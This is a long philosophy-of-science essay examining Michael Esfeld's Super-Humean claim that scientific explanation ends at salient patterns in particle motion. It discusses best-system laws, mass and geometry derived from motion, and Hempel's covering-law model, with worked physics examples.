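# Whether scientific explanation can stop at regularities in the motion of particles

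## The claim that explanation stops at patterns of motion

Unsupported stones fall, planets travel round the sun in near-ellipses, and opposite electric charges attract. Philosophers call these regularities, or patterns, in how things behave throughout the world's history. Physicists look for the regularities that hold most widely and write them down as laws of nature. Philosophers have two main views about what a law of nature is, apart from an equation in a textbook. One is that laws make things behave as they do, and the other is that laws only summarise how things behave.

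Some philosophers in the summarising camp also say that once physicists have found the main patterns in how particles move, science can explain nothing further, including why those patterns hold. Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of physics at the University of Lausanne, states this view most directly.

### Laws that summarise and laws that govern

Humeanism is the view that laws summarise what happens and do not make it happen. It is named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued that people have to understand necessity in nature in terms of the patterns they observe. Hildebrand notes in *Laws of Nature* that it is controversial whether Hume was a Humean in the modern sense. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), who criticise Humeanism, describe it as probably the leading family of views about laws.

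The modern source of this claim is the American philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1986 that the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". Each fact is something like the strength of an electric field at one point, or the presence of a bit of matter there. On this view, the mosaic includes every such fact, past, present and future, and no fact determines what any other must be. Everything else about the world depends on these facts. *Humean Supervenience* (Loewer 1996) repeats Lewis's comparison with a grid of pixels: when the right pixels fire, the grid shows a cube without anything further being added. For a Humean, laws are like the cube. Lewis identified them through what he called the best system, roughly the true description of the mosaic that best combines simplicity and informativeness.

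On the rival view, laws govern what happens by constraining or producing it, so they are more than summaries. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, defends a version in which the fundamental laws are basic facts that limit what the whole of space and time can contain. Other opponents of Humeanism look for necessity elsewhere, for example in dispositions, properties whose nature is to produce a certain behaviour in certain conditions. Hall, in *Humean Reductionism About Laws Of Nature*, uses the term the Schism for the disagreement over whether laws are "mere patterns in the phenomena" or something that governs them.

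In Hildebrand's thought experiment, the players of a video game explore a simulated world and try to work out the general rules of its program from what they observe. The simulated world is regular because the program, and ultimately the programmers, imposed the regularities on it. Non-Humeans think that something in our world likewise imposes its regularities, while Humeans think that nothing does. The two sides can agree on every equation in physics and still disagree about this, which is one reason no experiment has settled the matter.

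### Esfeld's statement of the claim

Esfeld's own view, Super-Humeanism, starts from a much barer mosaic than Lewis's. Take a world that consists of Newtonian point particles, which is Hall's test case. An ordinary Humean would put into the mosaic the positions, masses and charges of all the particles at all times. Esfeld takes out the masses and charges. What remains is point particles, the distances between them and the change in those distances, and he calls this the primitive ontology, meaning what the theory says simply exists. Mass, charge, fields, the laws and even the geometry of space make up the dynamical structure. They belong to the description of the motion and add nothing further to the world. (Mass, for instance, gets its definition from its role in describing how particles move.)

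In *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, Esfeld (2019) claims that our scientific understanding of the world "comes to an end" when it reaches the salient patterns in the motion of particles, such as attractive motion. These patterns are contingent, as the motion might have exhibited others. The laws describe the patterns and so depend on the motion. In Esfeld's words, "It is the particle motion that fixes the laws". He develops this view as part of his main argument, which is that if laws merely record how bodies move, human bodies included, then no law forces anyone to raise an arm.

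When Esfeld says that the motion comes first, he means that the laws depend on it, not that it comes earlier in time. They depend on the motion of everything in the universe over its whole history, including motion that has not happened yet. Esfeld is also a scientific realist. He thinks that the particles exist and that physicists can find out how they move, so he does not regard physics as only a device for making predictions.

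Esfeld says that Super-Humeanism cannot answer the question of why there are the patterns that there are. He then makes the separate claim that this question has no scientific answer.

Super-Humeans cannot answer it because they can appeal only to the motion and descriptions of the motion. *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property* (2015), a paper about mass, similarly concedes that even the laws of the best system cannot explain why particles follow a Newtonian trajectory. Opponents agree. Chen describes Humeanism as a view on which the patterns in nature are "ultimately unexplained", and regards it as highly revisionary for that reason.

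The claim that *science* has no answer is much bolder, because it concerns what any scientific inquiry could achieve. Someone could accept the concession and reject this claim. For example, a physicist might think that gravitational fields really exist and explain why bodies attract one another, and that Esfeld has lost the explanation by leaving fields out of his ontology. On that view, the missing answer is a defect of Super-Humeanism, whereas if Esfeld is right, science could not have supplied one.

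Esfeld's sentence is also limited to scientific explanation, so it leaves open whether the patterns have an explanation of another kind. Hildebrand separates the scientist's question of which laws there are from the philosopher's question of why nature contains regularities at all, and mentions that some non-Humeans answer the second question by appealing to a god who enforces the laws. A believer in such a god could accept Esfeld's sentence, and so could a philosopher who thinks that dispositions explain the patterns but that it takes metaphysics, not physics, to establish that dispositions exist.

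Esfeld would not welcome that second ally. Right after stating the claim, he argues that properties, forces, fields and primitive laws add no explanation, just as a sleep-inducing power doesn't explain why opium puts people to sleep. If the argument works, it counts against many metaphysical answers as well as scientific ones. But the statement that there is no scientific answer does not itself include this argument.

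He has since moved slightly away from Humeanism. Esfeld (2025), in *Primitive ontology, structural realism and the laws of nature*, keeps the account of laws and mass but adds what he calls a "non-Humean twist". On his view, only distances distinguish particles from one another, so no two particles can have exactly the same distances to everything else. A universe of three particles, for example, could never form an isosceles triangle, because nothing would distinguish the two particles at the base. Esfeld now counts this as a real but mild constraint on how matter can move. It excludes some arrangements but does not determine the actual course of events. It also does not make particles attract one another, so the question of why they do remains as open as it was in 2019.

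### Three questions about a falling stone

Suppose somebody drops a stone from a bridge twenty metres high and it hits the ground about two seconds later. One might want to know at least three things about this, and the claim that explanation stops at patterns bears on them differently.

Why did the stone land when it did? It started from rest at a height of twenty metres, air resistance made little difference, and stones near the earth's surface accelerate downwards at about 9.8 metres per second per second. A body that falls from rest with constant acceleration *g* takes a time of √(2*h*/*g*) to fall a height *h*, which here comes to about two seconds. Esfeld accepts this explanation. He says that the whole point of laws in physics is to explain observed phenomena by bringing them under a law, and he thinks that a Super-Humean can keep the usual philosophical accounts of how that works.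 The question about the stone is also an instance of what Esfeld, following Hall, takes to be the one fundamental why-question in physics: "Why are things located where they are, when they are?"

Or one might ask why this law holds and not another: why the acceleration is 9.8 m/s² and not 5 or 20, and why it is the same for a pebble and a boulder. Newton's law of gravitation explains both. The force on the stone is *GMm*/*r*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the earth, *m* the mass of the stone and *r* the stone's distance from the centre of the earth. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so *m* drops out, and the acceleration is *GM*/*r*² whatever the stone's mass. This comes to 9.8 m/s² with the measured values for the earth and about 1.6 m/s² with those for the moon, which is why stones fall more slowly there. The formula also shows that the original regularity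 was not quite exact, since the acceleration decreases very slightly with height.

Here a wider law has explained a narrower one, which Esfeld's claim allows. On his view, the narrow pattern in the motion of stones is part of a broader pattern that includes the motion of moons and planets. One can then ask what explains the broader pattern. Newton's law follows from Einstein's general theory of relativity as a very good approximation when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, and perhaps Einstein's equation will follow from something else. If the series ends, it ends with a law that no wider law explains. Humeans expect this, and so does Chen, who believes in governing laws and says that the fundamental laws have no explanation in terms of deeper principles.

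The remaining question is why there are any stable regularities at all. The stone fell today, and an identical stone will fall in the same way tomorrow. Logically, stones could have fallen on some days and hovered on others, with no pattern. A Humean cannot answer the question by citing a wider law, because for a Humean a wider law only describes a wider regularity, and one can ask the same question about that regularity.

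When Esfeld says that science cannot tell us why there are "the patterns in the particle motion that there are in fact", he does not separate this question from the question of why the most fundamental law is the one it is. One can answer either without answering the other. Chen answers the first by saying that laws constrain what can happen, but has no answer of that kind to the second. So Chen's explanations also end, but at the laws, one step beyond the patterns. Much of the dispute about Esfeld's claim is over whether that extra step explains anything.

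### Unexplained and unexplainable

A brute fact is a fact that has no explanation, which is different from a fact whose explanation nobody knows. For example, the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little with each orbit, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it shifts more than Newton's theory allows. The tiny excess, about 43 seconds of arc per century by the modern figure, went unexplained until Einstein accounted for it with general relativity in 1915, so it was never a brute fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* lists Mercury's orbit and the ocean tides among the regularities that scientists took to need explaining, in contrast to laws.

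Esfeld expects the dynamical structure to keep changing as physicists find simpler and more informative descriptions of motion, so a pattern that looks final today may turn out to be part of a wider one. This makes attractive motion a slightly awkward example. Anyone who said in 1900 that science could go no deeper than Newton's description of attraction would have been proved wrong within fifteen years. It is safer to read Esfeld's claim as being about whichever patterns a finished physics would end with, rather than the ones known today.

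The claim is weaker than it may sound, even about those patterns. A fact with no scientific explanation is a brute fact only if it has no other kind of explanation either. Hildebrand defines Humeanism as the view that nothing is ultimately responsible for the regularities in the world, which does rule out every kind of explanation. Esfeld's sentence is only about science, so getting from it to Humeanism in this sense requires a reason to think that where science has no answer, there is no answer.

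## How laws, mass and geometry are derived from particle motion

If mass, charge or space existed in addition to the moving particles, physicists could hope to use them to explain the motion, and explanation would not have to stop at the motion, where Esfeld stops it. He and his colleagues therefore try to recover everything else in physics from the motion alone. "Derive" is a slightly loose word for this, because nobody knows the complete history of every particle and physicists guess the laws from the small part they observe. Esfeld claims that the complete history determines which guess is right.

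### Particles and distances

Vassallo, Deckert and Esfeld (2016), in *Relationalism about mechanics based on a minimalist ontology of matter*, reduce the world of classical physics to two axioms. The first is that there are distances which individuate point particles, or "matter points", meaning that they make each one a distinct thing. The second is that the matter points are permanent while the distances between them change.

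The term "primitive ontology" is older than this use of it. Esfeld, Lazarovici and colleagues (2014), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Primitive Stuff*, trace it to a 1992 paper by Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì, who thought that the mathematics of quantum mechanics had to be about something and proposed particles with positions in space. Esfeld removes space from this ontology. If a particle sits at a point of space, one can ask what distinguishes that point from an empty one. He thinks mass cannot be the answer, because physicists introduce mass through its effect on how things move, which presupposes something that moves. That leaves only a featureless stuff about which nobody can say anything. Without points of space, the question does not arise, because all there is to being a particle is standing at certain distances from other particles.

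A universe of *N* particles contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 distances, because each particle is paired with *N* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four particles, for example, have six distances. (Esfeld's 2019 paper misprints the formula as 1/2(*N* − 1).) Each distance is greater than zero and is the same in both directions. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two particles is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Only the ratios of distances matter, so doubling every distance would change nothing.

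The final rule is that no two particles may have the same list of distances to the rest. It excludes a universe of three particles in an isosceles triangle, and also one of four particles in a square, because every corner of a square has the same list: two sides and a diagonal. Many other relations could not distinguish objects at all. Lewis noticed that the relations of having like charge and having opposite charge fail once there are three objects, because at least two of them must have like charges, and then nothing distinguishes those two.

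Vassallo and colleagues treat time similarly, as the order in which the distances change. They would count the history of the universe run at double speed as the same history, because the same arrangements would occur in the same order. A clock is just a part of the universe, such as the hand of a watch, that people use to measure changes in other parts.

### Why distances alone give only a list

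Physics done with only these materials would be an extremely long list of changes, because the distances at one moment contain no information about what happens next.

In a universe of three bodies in an unevenly spaced row, Newton's laws allow the bodies to start from rest and fall together. If the spacing is right for their masses, they could instead circle one another with all three distances constant. At the first instant, the distances are the same in both cases and none is changing. Newton could say that only the second system is rotating in absolute space, but Esfeld's account has no absolute space. Vassallo and colleagues reply that a physicist may still use the angular momentum of the universe, a number for its total rotation. On their view, this number is a convenient way to capture how the distances change over the whole history, and using it does not commit anyone to a space in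 which the universe turns. They accept that a law using only distances would be extremely complicated.

One could instead rewrite physics so that its equations mention only relative positions. The philosopher Gordon Belot has proposed such a version of Newtonian mechanics. It covers universes that do not rotate as a whole, and ours appears not to. Vassallo and colleagues object that it still contains an absolute measure of time. More importantly, any such theory still needs masses and constants of nature, so anyone who wants to keep these out of the ontology still needs the Humean strategy, which keeps ordinary physics as it stands but holds that not everything in it names something that exists.

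Physicists supplement the distances between particles with a geometry, parameters such as mass, and laws. Esfeld says that these come as a package. This looks circular, because the law of gravitation mentions mass, while mass is whatever plays the role that the law describes. He answers that physicists conjecture all of them at once and then make them precise together. The equations *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, for example, fix the values of *x* and *y* only when taken together. Interdependent definitions can be harmless in the same way, provided that the motion of the particles favours one package over its rivals.

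### Mass from acceleration

Newton defined the quantity of matter, which he also called mass, in terms of density and volume. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach objected that this definition is circular, because density is only mass per unit of volume. He wrote that the true definition comes "only from the dynamical relations of bodies".

Suppose two bodies, A and B, accelerate towards each other, A at 3 metres per second squared and B at 1. By Newton's laws, the forces on them are equal and opposite, and force is mass times acceleration, so B has three times the mass of A. For Mach, saying that B has three times the mass of A means that A accelerates three times as much as B when they interact. If we choose A's mass as the unit, B has a mass of 3.

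The definition is useful only because the ratios fit together. Suppose that B and a third body C accelerate towards each other in the ratio 2 to 1, so that C has a mass of 6. For the masses to be consistent, A and C must then accelerate in the ratio 6 to 1. Bodies do behave this way, though logic does not guarantee it, so one number for each body is enough. For a hundred bodies, a hundred masses replace separate ratios for 4,950 pairs. The same number measures both how strongly a body resists acceleration and how strongly it and other bodies attract one another by gravity. *Quantity of Matter or Intrinsic Property* points out that these could have been different quantities, and that their equality is an empirical fact.

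On Esfeld's view, mass is nothing more than this role. A particle has a certain mass because it and everything else move in a certain way, not the other way around. Charge works similarly, except that the pattern of motion includes repulsion as well as attraction. In his 2025 paper, Esfeld writes that some particles are electrons because they move "electronwise".

Hall, who had sketched this approach earlier, calls mass and charge "manufactured" magnitudes. For him, the fundamental why-question is why things are where they are. Physicists introduce new magnitudes to answer it, and the new why-questions these raise are derivative. Suppose we pretend that each particle has two unchanging numbers, and very simple equations using those numbers then capture a great deal about the motions. On Hall's proposal, the motions that make this pretence so successful also make it literally true that the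 particles have mass and charge. This differs from instrumentalism, which holds that statements about mass are neither true nor false.

The proposal makes masses depend on particles' paths, so two worlds with the same paths cannot differ in their masses. If mass were instead a property over and above motion, there could be a world whose particles follow exactly the same paths as ours but have their masses shuffled at random, and its inhabitants could not discover by observation that they had the masses wrong. A drawback of the proposal is that a particle's mass today depends on what particles everywhere do throughout history, and Hall admits that most people think of mass quite differently.

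### Frames of reference and geometry

The example of A and B assumes a frame of reference, a standpoint from which to measure each body's motion. The distances between the bodies give only their acceleration towards each other, 4 metres per second squared. We need the frame to divide this into 3 for A and 1 for B. In a frame fixed to A, for instance, A does not accelerate and B accelerates at 4, so Mach's recipe gives a meaningless mass ratio. Newton would have measured the accelerations against absolute space.

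The philosopher Nick Huggett, in *The regularity account of relational spacetime* (2006), found a way to do without absolute space. Martens (2017) traces Huggett's starting point to Bas van Fraassen, who observed in 1970 that certain frames can be singled out without absolute space, as the frames in which Newton's laws are true.

Huggett takes the whole history of distances between bodies as given. He ties each frame to a material body that stays at its origin, and relates the frames to one another by shifts and rotations that preserve distances. In most frames the motions look complicated. To someone on a merry-go-round, for example, the distant stars move in circles for no apparent reason. In some frames, however, bodies that are far from everything else move in straight lines at constant speed, and a few short equations cover all the other motions. Huggett defines the laws as those of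 the best system for the whole history, and the inertial frames as the ones in which those laws hold. A body's acceleration is then its departure from the simple pattern of motion seen in such a frame. The frame fixed to A is not inertial, because in it every other body in the universe has an extra acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, which no sensible law would account for.

Inertial frames, laws and masses are therefore derived together, and so is geometry. The rules for distances do not by themselves imply that space is three-dimensional or Euclidean. They allow five particles to be almost equally far from one another, for example, whereas three-dimensional Euclidean space allows at most four, arranged in a nearly regular tetrahedron. If the particles in our universe never form such a group of five, that is a regularity, and an extremely useful one because it lets us describe their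 distances with far fewer numbers. A hundred particles have 4,950 distances between them, but three coordinates for each particle make only 300 numbers. Six of those record only the position and orientation of the whole arrangement, which a relationalist can ignore. The remaining 294 numbers determine all 4,950 distances.

*Leibnizian relationalism for general relativistic physics* (2016) concludes that Euclidean geometry is the simplest and most informative geometry for representing the history of distances. The physicist may even choose the number of dimensions, as long as the choice allows the best possible description. Lazarovici, one of Esfeld's collaborators, writes that on this approach the absolute space of Newtonian mechanics is merely a tool for description.

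All this concerns classical mechanics, and it is not clear whether the geometry of other theories can also be treated as a summary of motion. In *Regularity Relationalism and the Constructivist Project*, Stevens set out a version of Huggett's account for special relativity, in which the geometry of spacetime would depend on the best system's laws. He started from matter with even less structure than Esfeld allows and found that the account fails in the simplest cases, though he did not think this should necessarily discourage its defenders.

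### How systems compete

In the accounts described so far, the best system determines which frames, masses and geometry are correct, so these depend on how that system is chosen. *Laws beyond spacetime* (2021) gives the usual definition of laws as the axioms and theorems of the best system.

Suppose A and B start at rest 100 metres apart and keep the same accelerations until they nearly meet. (Real gravity would grow stronger as they approached.) After each second, the gap between them in metres is 98, 92, 82, 68, 50, 28 and then 2. One candidate system is the table of these numbers. It is true, but it does not give the gap after three and a half seconds, and a table that covered every instant would be endless. Another candidate is "The bodies get closer", which is simple but uninformative. A third is the formula *d* = 100 − 2*t*², where *d* is the gap in metres and *t* the time in seconds.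 It is shorter than the table and gives the gap at every moment, including 75.5 metres after three and a half seconds.

The advantage grows with the number of cases. If a thousand pairs of bodies behave like this but start from different gaps and speeds, we can replace a thousand tables with two starting values for each pair and one law they all share, which is that the gap's rate of change falls by 4 metres per second every second. Newton's law of gravitation covers falling stones, moons and comets in the same way, with masses and positions among the starting values.

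This competition also gives a meaning to Esfeld's word "salient". A pattern is a law because of its place in the best system, which depends on what other patterns there are. Being noticed, which is what "salient" suggests in everyday speech, does not make it a law, although Esfeld does call attraction perhaps the most striking pattern in how bodies move. Loewer borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. There are no solid one-ton spheres of uranium and, presumably, none of gold. Only the statement about uranium is a law, because quantum theory together with facts about the nature of uranium rules such spheres out. Nothing in physics rules out the gold ones, and adding an axiom about gold would complicate the system too much to be worthwhile.

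Hall found a flaw in the scoring, though. Suppose the universe contains exactly 2⁶⁴ particles. Adding this fact to a system makes it much more informative and hardly any more complicated, so the number of particles would count as a law, which seems wrong. Worse, one can code the complete state of the universe at a moment into a single number by interleaving the digits of all the coordinates, masses and charges (0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324). With that number as an extra constant of nature, Newton's laws would allow only the actual history. The number would be extremely long, but physicists do not require constants to be short.

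Hall's remedy is to count only information about how states develop, and to reward a system for allowing many different starting points. The starting gaps of the thousand pairs would then stay outside the law. This matches what Esfeld wants from the dynamical structure, which is supposed to give the development of the universe from any initial arrangement, not only the actual one. Hall thinks the remedy leaves Humeans with a new difficulty. If a law only summarises what actually happens, it is hard to see why a good summary should leave out easily stated information about the actual starting point in order to cover starting points that never occurred.

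### The language of the best system

A system's simplicity depends on the words used to state it. Lewis saw that one could cheat by inventing a predicate, F, that applies to things only in a world where everything happens exactly as it does in ours. The single axiom "Everything is F" would then be very short and maximally informative, and every regularity in the world would count as a law. He therefore let the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark real divisions in the world. Loewer objects that if naturalness is a basic fact, we might know every other truth and still be unable to tell which statements are laws.

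Esfeld has a further reason not to adopt Lewis's solution. On Esfeld's view, mass and charge are not natural properties, because they are not basic features of the world. A system limited to terms for what fundamentally exists could only be an endless list of distances. He therefore has to allow systems to contain other terms, and he needs some way to exclude F.

Loewer suggests a better alternative, which is to score a system by its theorems instead of by how many possibilities it excludes. Theorems about the positions and motions of ordinary objects earn extra credit, and theorems with longer proofs earn less. "Everything is F" has no theorems about where any planet will be. To get one, we would have to spell out what F means, which would require the long list that F was supposed to replace. Mass does well on this test because a few masses and a short equation yield any number of predictions.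 Loewer presents this only as a suggestion, and nobody has shown that it works in detail, but it does explain the advantage mass has over F.

Hall argues that whoever judges the competition between candidate systems needs some information that is specified independently of which system wins. The judge can do without facts about mass and charge, but Hall asks what she has left to go on if she also lacks facts about positions. For Esfeld, the distances between particles provide this information, so the competition cannot itself show that distances are all that exist.

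### Is simplicity in the eye of the physicist?

Simplicity, informativeness and the right balance between them look like human standards. Lewis worried about the "ratbag idealist", who says that we can change laws of nature we dislike by changing how we think.

Lewis hoped that one system would turn out to be so far ahead of its rivals that it would come out best on any reasonable standards. A linear function, for example, is simpler than one involving fourth powers whatever anybody thinks. Loewer adds that the regularities themselves do not depend on us. Stones would fall just the same if nobody cared about simplicity, and the only question is whether the regularity would still be a law. He also suggests that we should always apply our actual standards, even when asking what the laws would have been if people had thought differently. Lewis had once said this too, but came to regard it as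 a cosmetic remedy.

Hall responds more aggressively, arguing that believers in governing laws also use simplicity to work out what the laws are. If simplicity were merely a quirk of human psychology, they would be treating that quirk as evidence about a deep feature of the world, which he finds much crazier than anything the Humean says. A Humean needn't worry if it were one, just as biologists needn't worry that biologists with different interests might draw the line between living and non-living things elsewhere.

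I think Hall is right that this is no special problem for Humeans about laws, but more is at stake for a Super-Humean.

If a change of standards made a different system the best one, the masses of the particles and perhaps the geometry of space would change, as well as which regularities are laws. Only the distances between particles and the changes in those distances would stay the same. Which patterns count as salient, and so where explanation is supposed to end, would then depend partly on physicists' standards. Esfeld therefore needs one system to be clearly best, as Lewis hoped, more than Lewis did.

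### Esfeld's revision of 2025

The rule that no two particles may have the same list of distances excludes symmetrical universes. Esfeld and his co-authors noted this in 2016 and called it unobjectionable, since nobody needs such universes to account for what we observe. In 2025 Esfeld gave the rule a non-Humean reading, describing it as a mild "primitive modality", a basic fact about what is possible. The rule holds however the particles move, so unlike the law of gravitation, it cannot be a summary of their motion.

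The restriction is severe for very small universes. In a universe that contains only the sun, the earth and the moon, each as a single point, the moon is sometimes nearer to the sun than the earth is and sometimes farther away, so about twice a month the two are equally far from it. The three points then form one of the isosceles triangles that Esfeld's rule forbids, although Newton's laws permit the motion. The real universe has countless other bodies at different distances from the earth and the moon, and two particles would break the rule only if they matched in all those distances at once, which will practically never happen.

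The rule excludes any law on which every possible history ends in a perfectly symmetrical arrangement, since no universe that Esfeld allows could obey it. An acceptable law, such as Newton's, can still have some solutions that end this way. Esfeld and his colleagues treat those solutions as surplus mathematics that describes no possible state of affairs.

The rule that particles must have different lists of distances does not explain attraction, because it allows repulsion equally. Three particles at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another satisfy the rule, and still do if all the distances shrink or grow in proportion, or stay the same. Particles could also obey a version of Newton's law of gravitation with the sign reversed, so that masses repelled each other, and still have different lists of distances. In Esfeld's account, attraction is still something that particles do, and the mass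 physicists cite in describing it comes from the same motion.

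## Explaining by covering laws, and where it stops

Physicists use mass and geometry to explain things all the time, even if both are only ways of describing motion. Esfeld claims that a Super-Humean can keep these explanations and the usual philosophical accounts of how they work. The first account he lists is explanation by covering laws, whose classic statement is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948).

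### An argument with a law in it

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. The mercury then warms too and expands much more than the glass, so the column rises.

Hempel and Oppenheim treat this explanation as an argument. Some of its premises describe particular conditions, such as that the tube is made of glass and the water is hot. The others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The conclusion is that the mercury first drops and then rises. In general:

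*C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₖ (particular conditions)
*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ᵣ (general laws)
Therefore *E* (the event in question)

Such an argument has to meet four conditions to count as an explanation:

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the conclusion does not follow without them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the premises.
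4. The premises are true.

The first condition already implies the third, because premises that entail something observable can be tested. The second condition excludes arguments like "The soap bubbles grew and then shrank, so they grew", which Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gives as a valid argument that explains nothing.

The fourth condition requires the premises to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support them. But then an explanation could be correct for a century and stop being correct when new evidence came in, whereas we would normally say that it had been wrong all along.

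None of the conditions mentions causes or necessity. A law has to be general and true, and the conclusion has to follow from it. A Humean can easily accept these conditions.

### Deriving one regularity from another

The same kind of argument can explain a law. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. The premises include Newton's laws, which give the acceleration as *GM*/*R*², as they did for the stone dropped from the bridge. The particular conditions are the earth's mass *M*, 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and its radius *R*, 6.37 × 10⁶ metres. With *G* = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units, the acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared.

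Strictly speaking, Newton's laws contradict the law they are supposed to explain, because they imply that the stone's acceleration increases as it falls, by about six parts in a million over twenty metres. Hempel therefore called this an approximate explanation. He added that such a theory also indicates why earlier laws passed their tests without being exactly true, where people had tested them only within a limited range, such as short falls.

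Kepler's third law relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun. The derivation is short if we treat the orbits as circles and the sun as fixed. A planet moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*. If the sun's gravity is the only force on it, then

*GM*/*r*² = *v*²/*r*,

where *M* is now the mass of the sun. The planet travels a distance of 2π*r* in one year of length *T*, so *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. Substituting this and rearranging gives

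*T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³.

The expression in brackets is the same for every planet, so the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9, earth years, which matches its observed length.

Kepler already knew this pattern. The derivation shows that the cube comes from the way gravity weakens with distance. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, *T*² would be proportional to *r*⁴. The derivation also gives corrections to the pattern. The sun moves slightly in response to Jupiter's pull, which makes Jupiter's year about two days shorter than the simple formula implies, and the planets disturb one another's orbits. Hempel regarded the ability to calculate such departures as one of the main credentials of Newton's theory.

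A Humean can accept every step, since each derivation takes us from a wider regularity to a narrower one. But it is hard to say what "wider" means. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that one can combine Kepler's laws with Boyle's law about the pressure and volume of gases, then derive Kepler's laws from the combination. This derivation is valid, but it only uses Kepler's laws to explain themselves. Hempel and Oppenheim had no general way to distinguish it from the derivation from Newton's laws, so they restricted their exact definition of explanation to particular events. Later philosophers tried to use unification to draw the distinction.

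### The last law

General relativity explains Newton's law of gravitation in the same approximate way. In that theory, matter and energy curve spacetime, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest paths available in it. For Mercury, the corrections to Newton's law are roughly a few parts in a hundred million, enough to account for the extra shift in its orbit. Many physicists hope to derive Einstein's equation from a quantum theory of gravity. If they succeed, one can still ask what explains the laws of that theory.

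The second condition requires an explanation to have a law among its premises. The model therefore cannot explain the most general law, since there is no wider law to use as a premise. It also cannot explain why there are any laws at all, because any explanation would have to assume one.

This is hard to count as a defect, because every derivation has premises. Unless the series of laws goes on for ever or runs in a circle, it has to end with one that nobody can derive, which is what people usually mean by a fundamental law. Sean Carroll (2018), in *Why Is There Something, Rather Than Nothing?*, argues similarly that any account of the universe's existence must end in brute facts. Hempel, quoted in an online essay with almost the same title, thought that people who ask why there is something rather than nothing want an explanation that does not assume that anything exists, and he called such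 an explanation "a logical impossibility".

Hempel did not expect scientists to reach a final law, though. In *Limits of a deductive construal of the function of scientific theories* (1988), he wrote that every theory eventually proves inadequate and gives way to a better one, so the search in basic science never ends. Because this claim is about scientists' theories, there could still be a most fundamental law that nobody ever gets exactly right.

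The covering-law model gives Esfeld only limited support. If scientific explanation is just derivation from laws, then the most fundamental regularities have no scientific explanation. But this conclusion follows from the definition of explanation, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that science also explains in other ways. The model also leaves open what a law is, so Chen could use the same derivations.

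### Gold spheres and uranium spheres

A true generalisation does not always explain its instances. Hempel and Oppenheim imagine a basket that contains only red apples. The fact that they are all red does not explain why any particular one is red. Hempel later used the example of a school board whose members are all bald. Membership does not explain why one of them is bald, and a man with hair would not go bald by joining. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it in that way. Following the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, Hempel took support for such claims about what would have happened as a mark of a law.

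In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim tried to define laws by their form. A fundamental law had to be true, universal and free of references to particular objects, which rules out "every apple in the basket is red." They saw that an invented word could hide the reference to the basket. If "ferple" means anything that is either an apple in the basket or a sample of ferric oxide, then "everything ferple is red" is true and doesn't mention the basket. So they also excluded words whose meaning depends on a particular object, though they could not say precisely which words those were.

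Even if they had succeeded, the definition would have let in accidents. Take these two statements:

- No gold sphere is a mile wide.
- No uranium sphere is a mile wide.

The first statement is presumably true, since a mile-wide sphere of gold would contain about 42 billion tonnes, roughly 200,000 times as much as people have ever mined. The statement mentions no particular object, and we could even replace the mile with the length of a row of 5.6 trillion gold atoms. It therefore fits the 1948 definition of a fundamental law, although nothing in physics prevents such a sphere from existing. If the uranium is uranium-235, however, a bare sphere of it starts a runaway chain reaction at a width of about 17 centimetres, so nobody could assemble one a mile wide. By 1965 Hempel had conceded that he had no fully satisfactory account of the difference between laws and other generalisations.

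The covering-law model thus needs an account of laws from elsewhere, and the best-system account can provide one. It treats the mile-wide spheres the same way as Reichenbach's one-ton spheres. Only the statement about uranium follows from the best system, which includes the nuclear physics behind that statement because the same physics also covers reactors, stars and radioactive rocks.

The best-system account also allows for laws that have no instances. Hempel describes a sphere with the same density as the earth and twice its radius. Its mass would be eight times the earth's and the square of its radius four times as large, so bodies near its surface would accelerate downwards at 19.6 metres per second squared, twice the rate on earth. This seems to be a law whether or not such a sphere exists. On the best-system account it is a law because it follows from Newton's laws, even if it has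 no instances of its own. A Humean who equated laws with observed regularities would have trouble accounting for it.

Hempel sounds as if he is rejecting Humeanism when he says that laws are not just "conveniently telescoped summaries" of finite sets of data, because a law applies to future and unobserved cases and implies what would have happened in cases that never arose. But Humean laws also cover the future and the unobserved, because they summarise the whole of history, and Esfeld's laws are supposed to cover cases that never arose too. Newton's laws imply that the stone would have fallen for about three seconds if somebody had dropped it from 45 metres instead of twenty. A Humean can assert this by holding the best system fixed and changing the height, but she cannot add that something in the world beyond the actual motions would have made the stone take three seconds.

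The best system has more trouble with statistics. Chris Dorst, in *Humean Laws, Explanatory Circularity, and the Aim of Scientific Explanation*, points out that an efficient summary of the universe might well include the average lifespan of stars or the spread of galaxies' diameters. These facts are informative and short to state, but they do not look like laws of physics. Dorst, who defends Humeanism, would choose the system most useful to creatures like us for making predictions. Such a system has to apply widely and describe how things develop over time, without requiring information from the other side of the universe. The average lifespan of stars does badly by this standard, and so does the fact about gold spheres. But this standard makes laws depend more openly on human needs and limitations, and for a Super-Humean the same is true of the masses of the particles.

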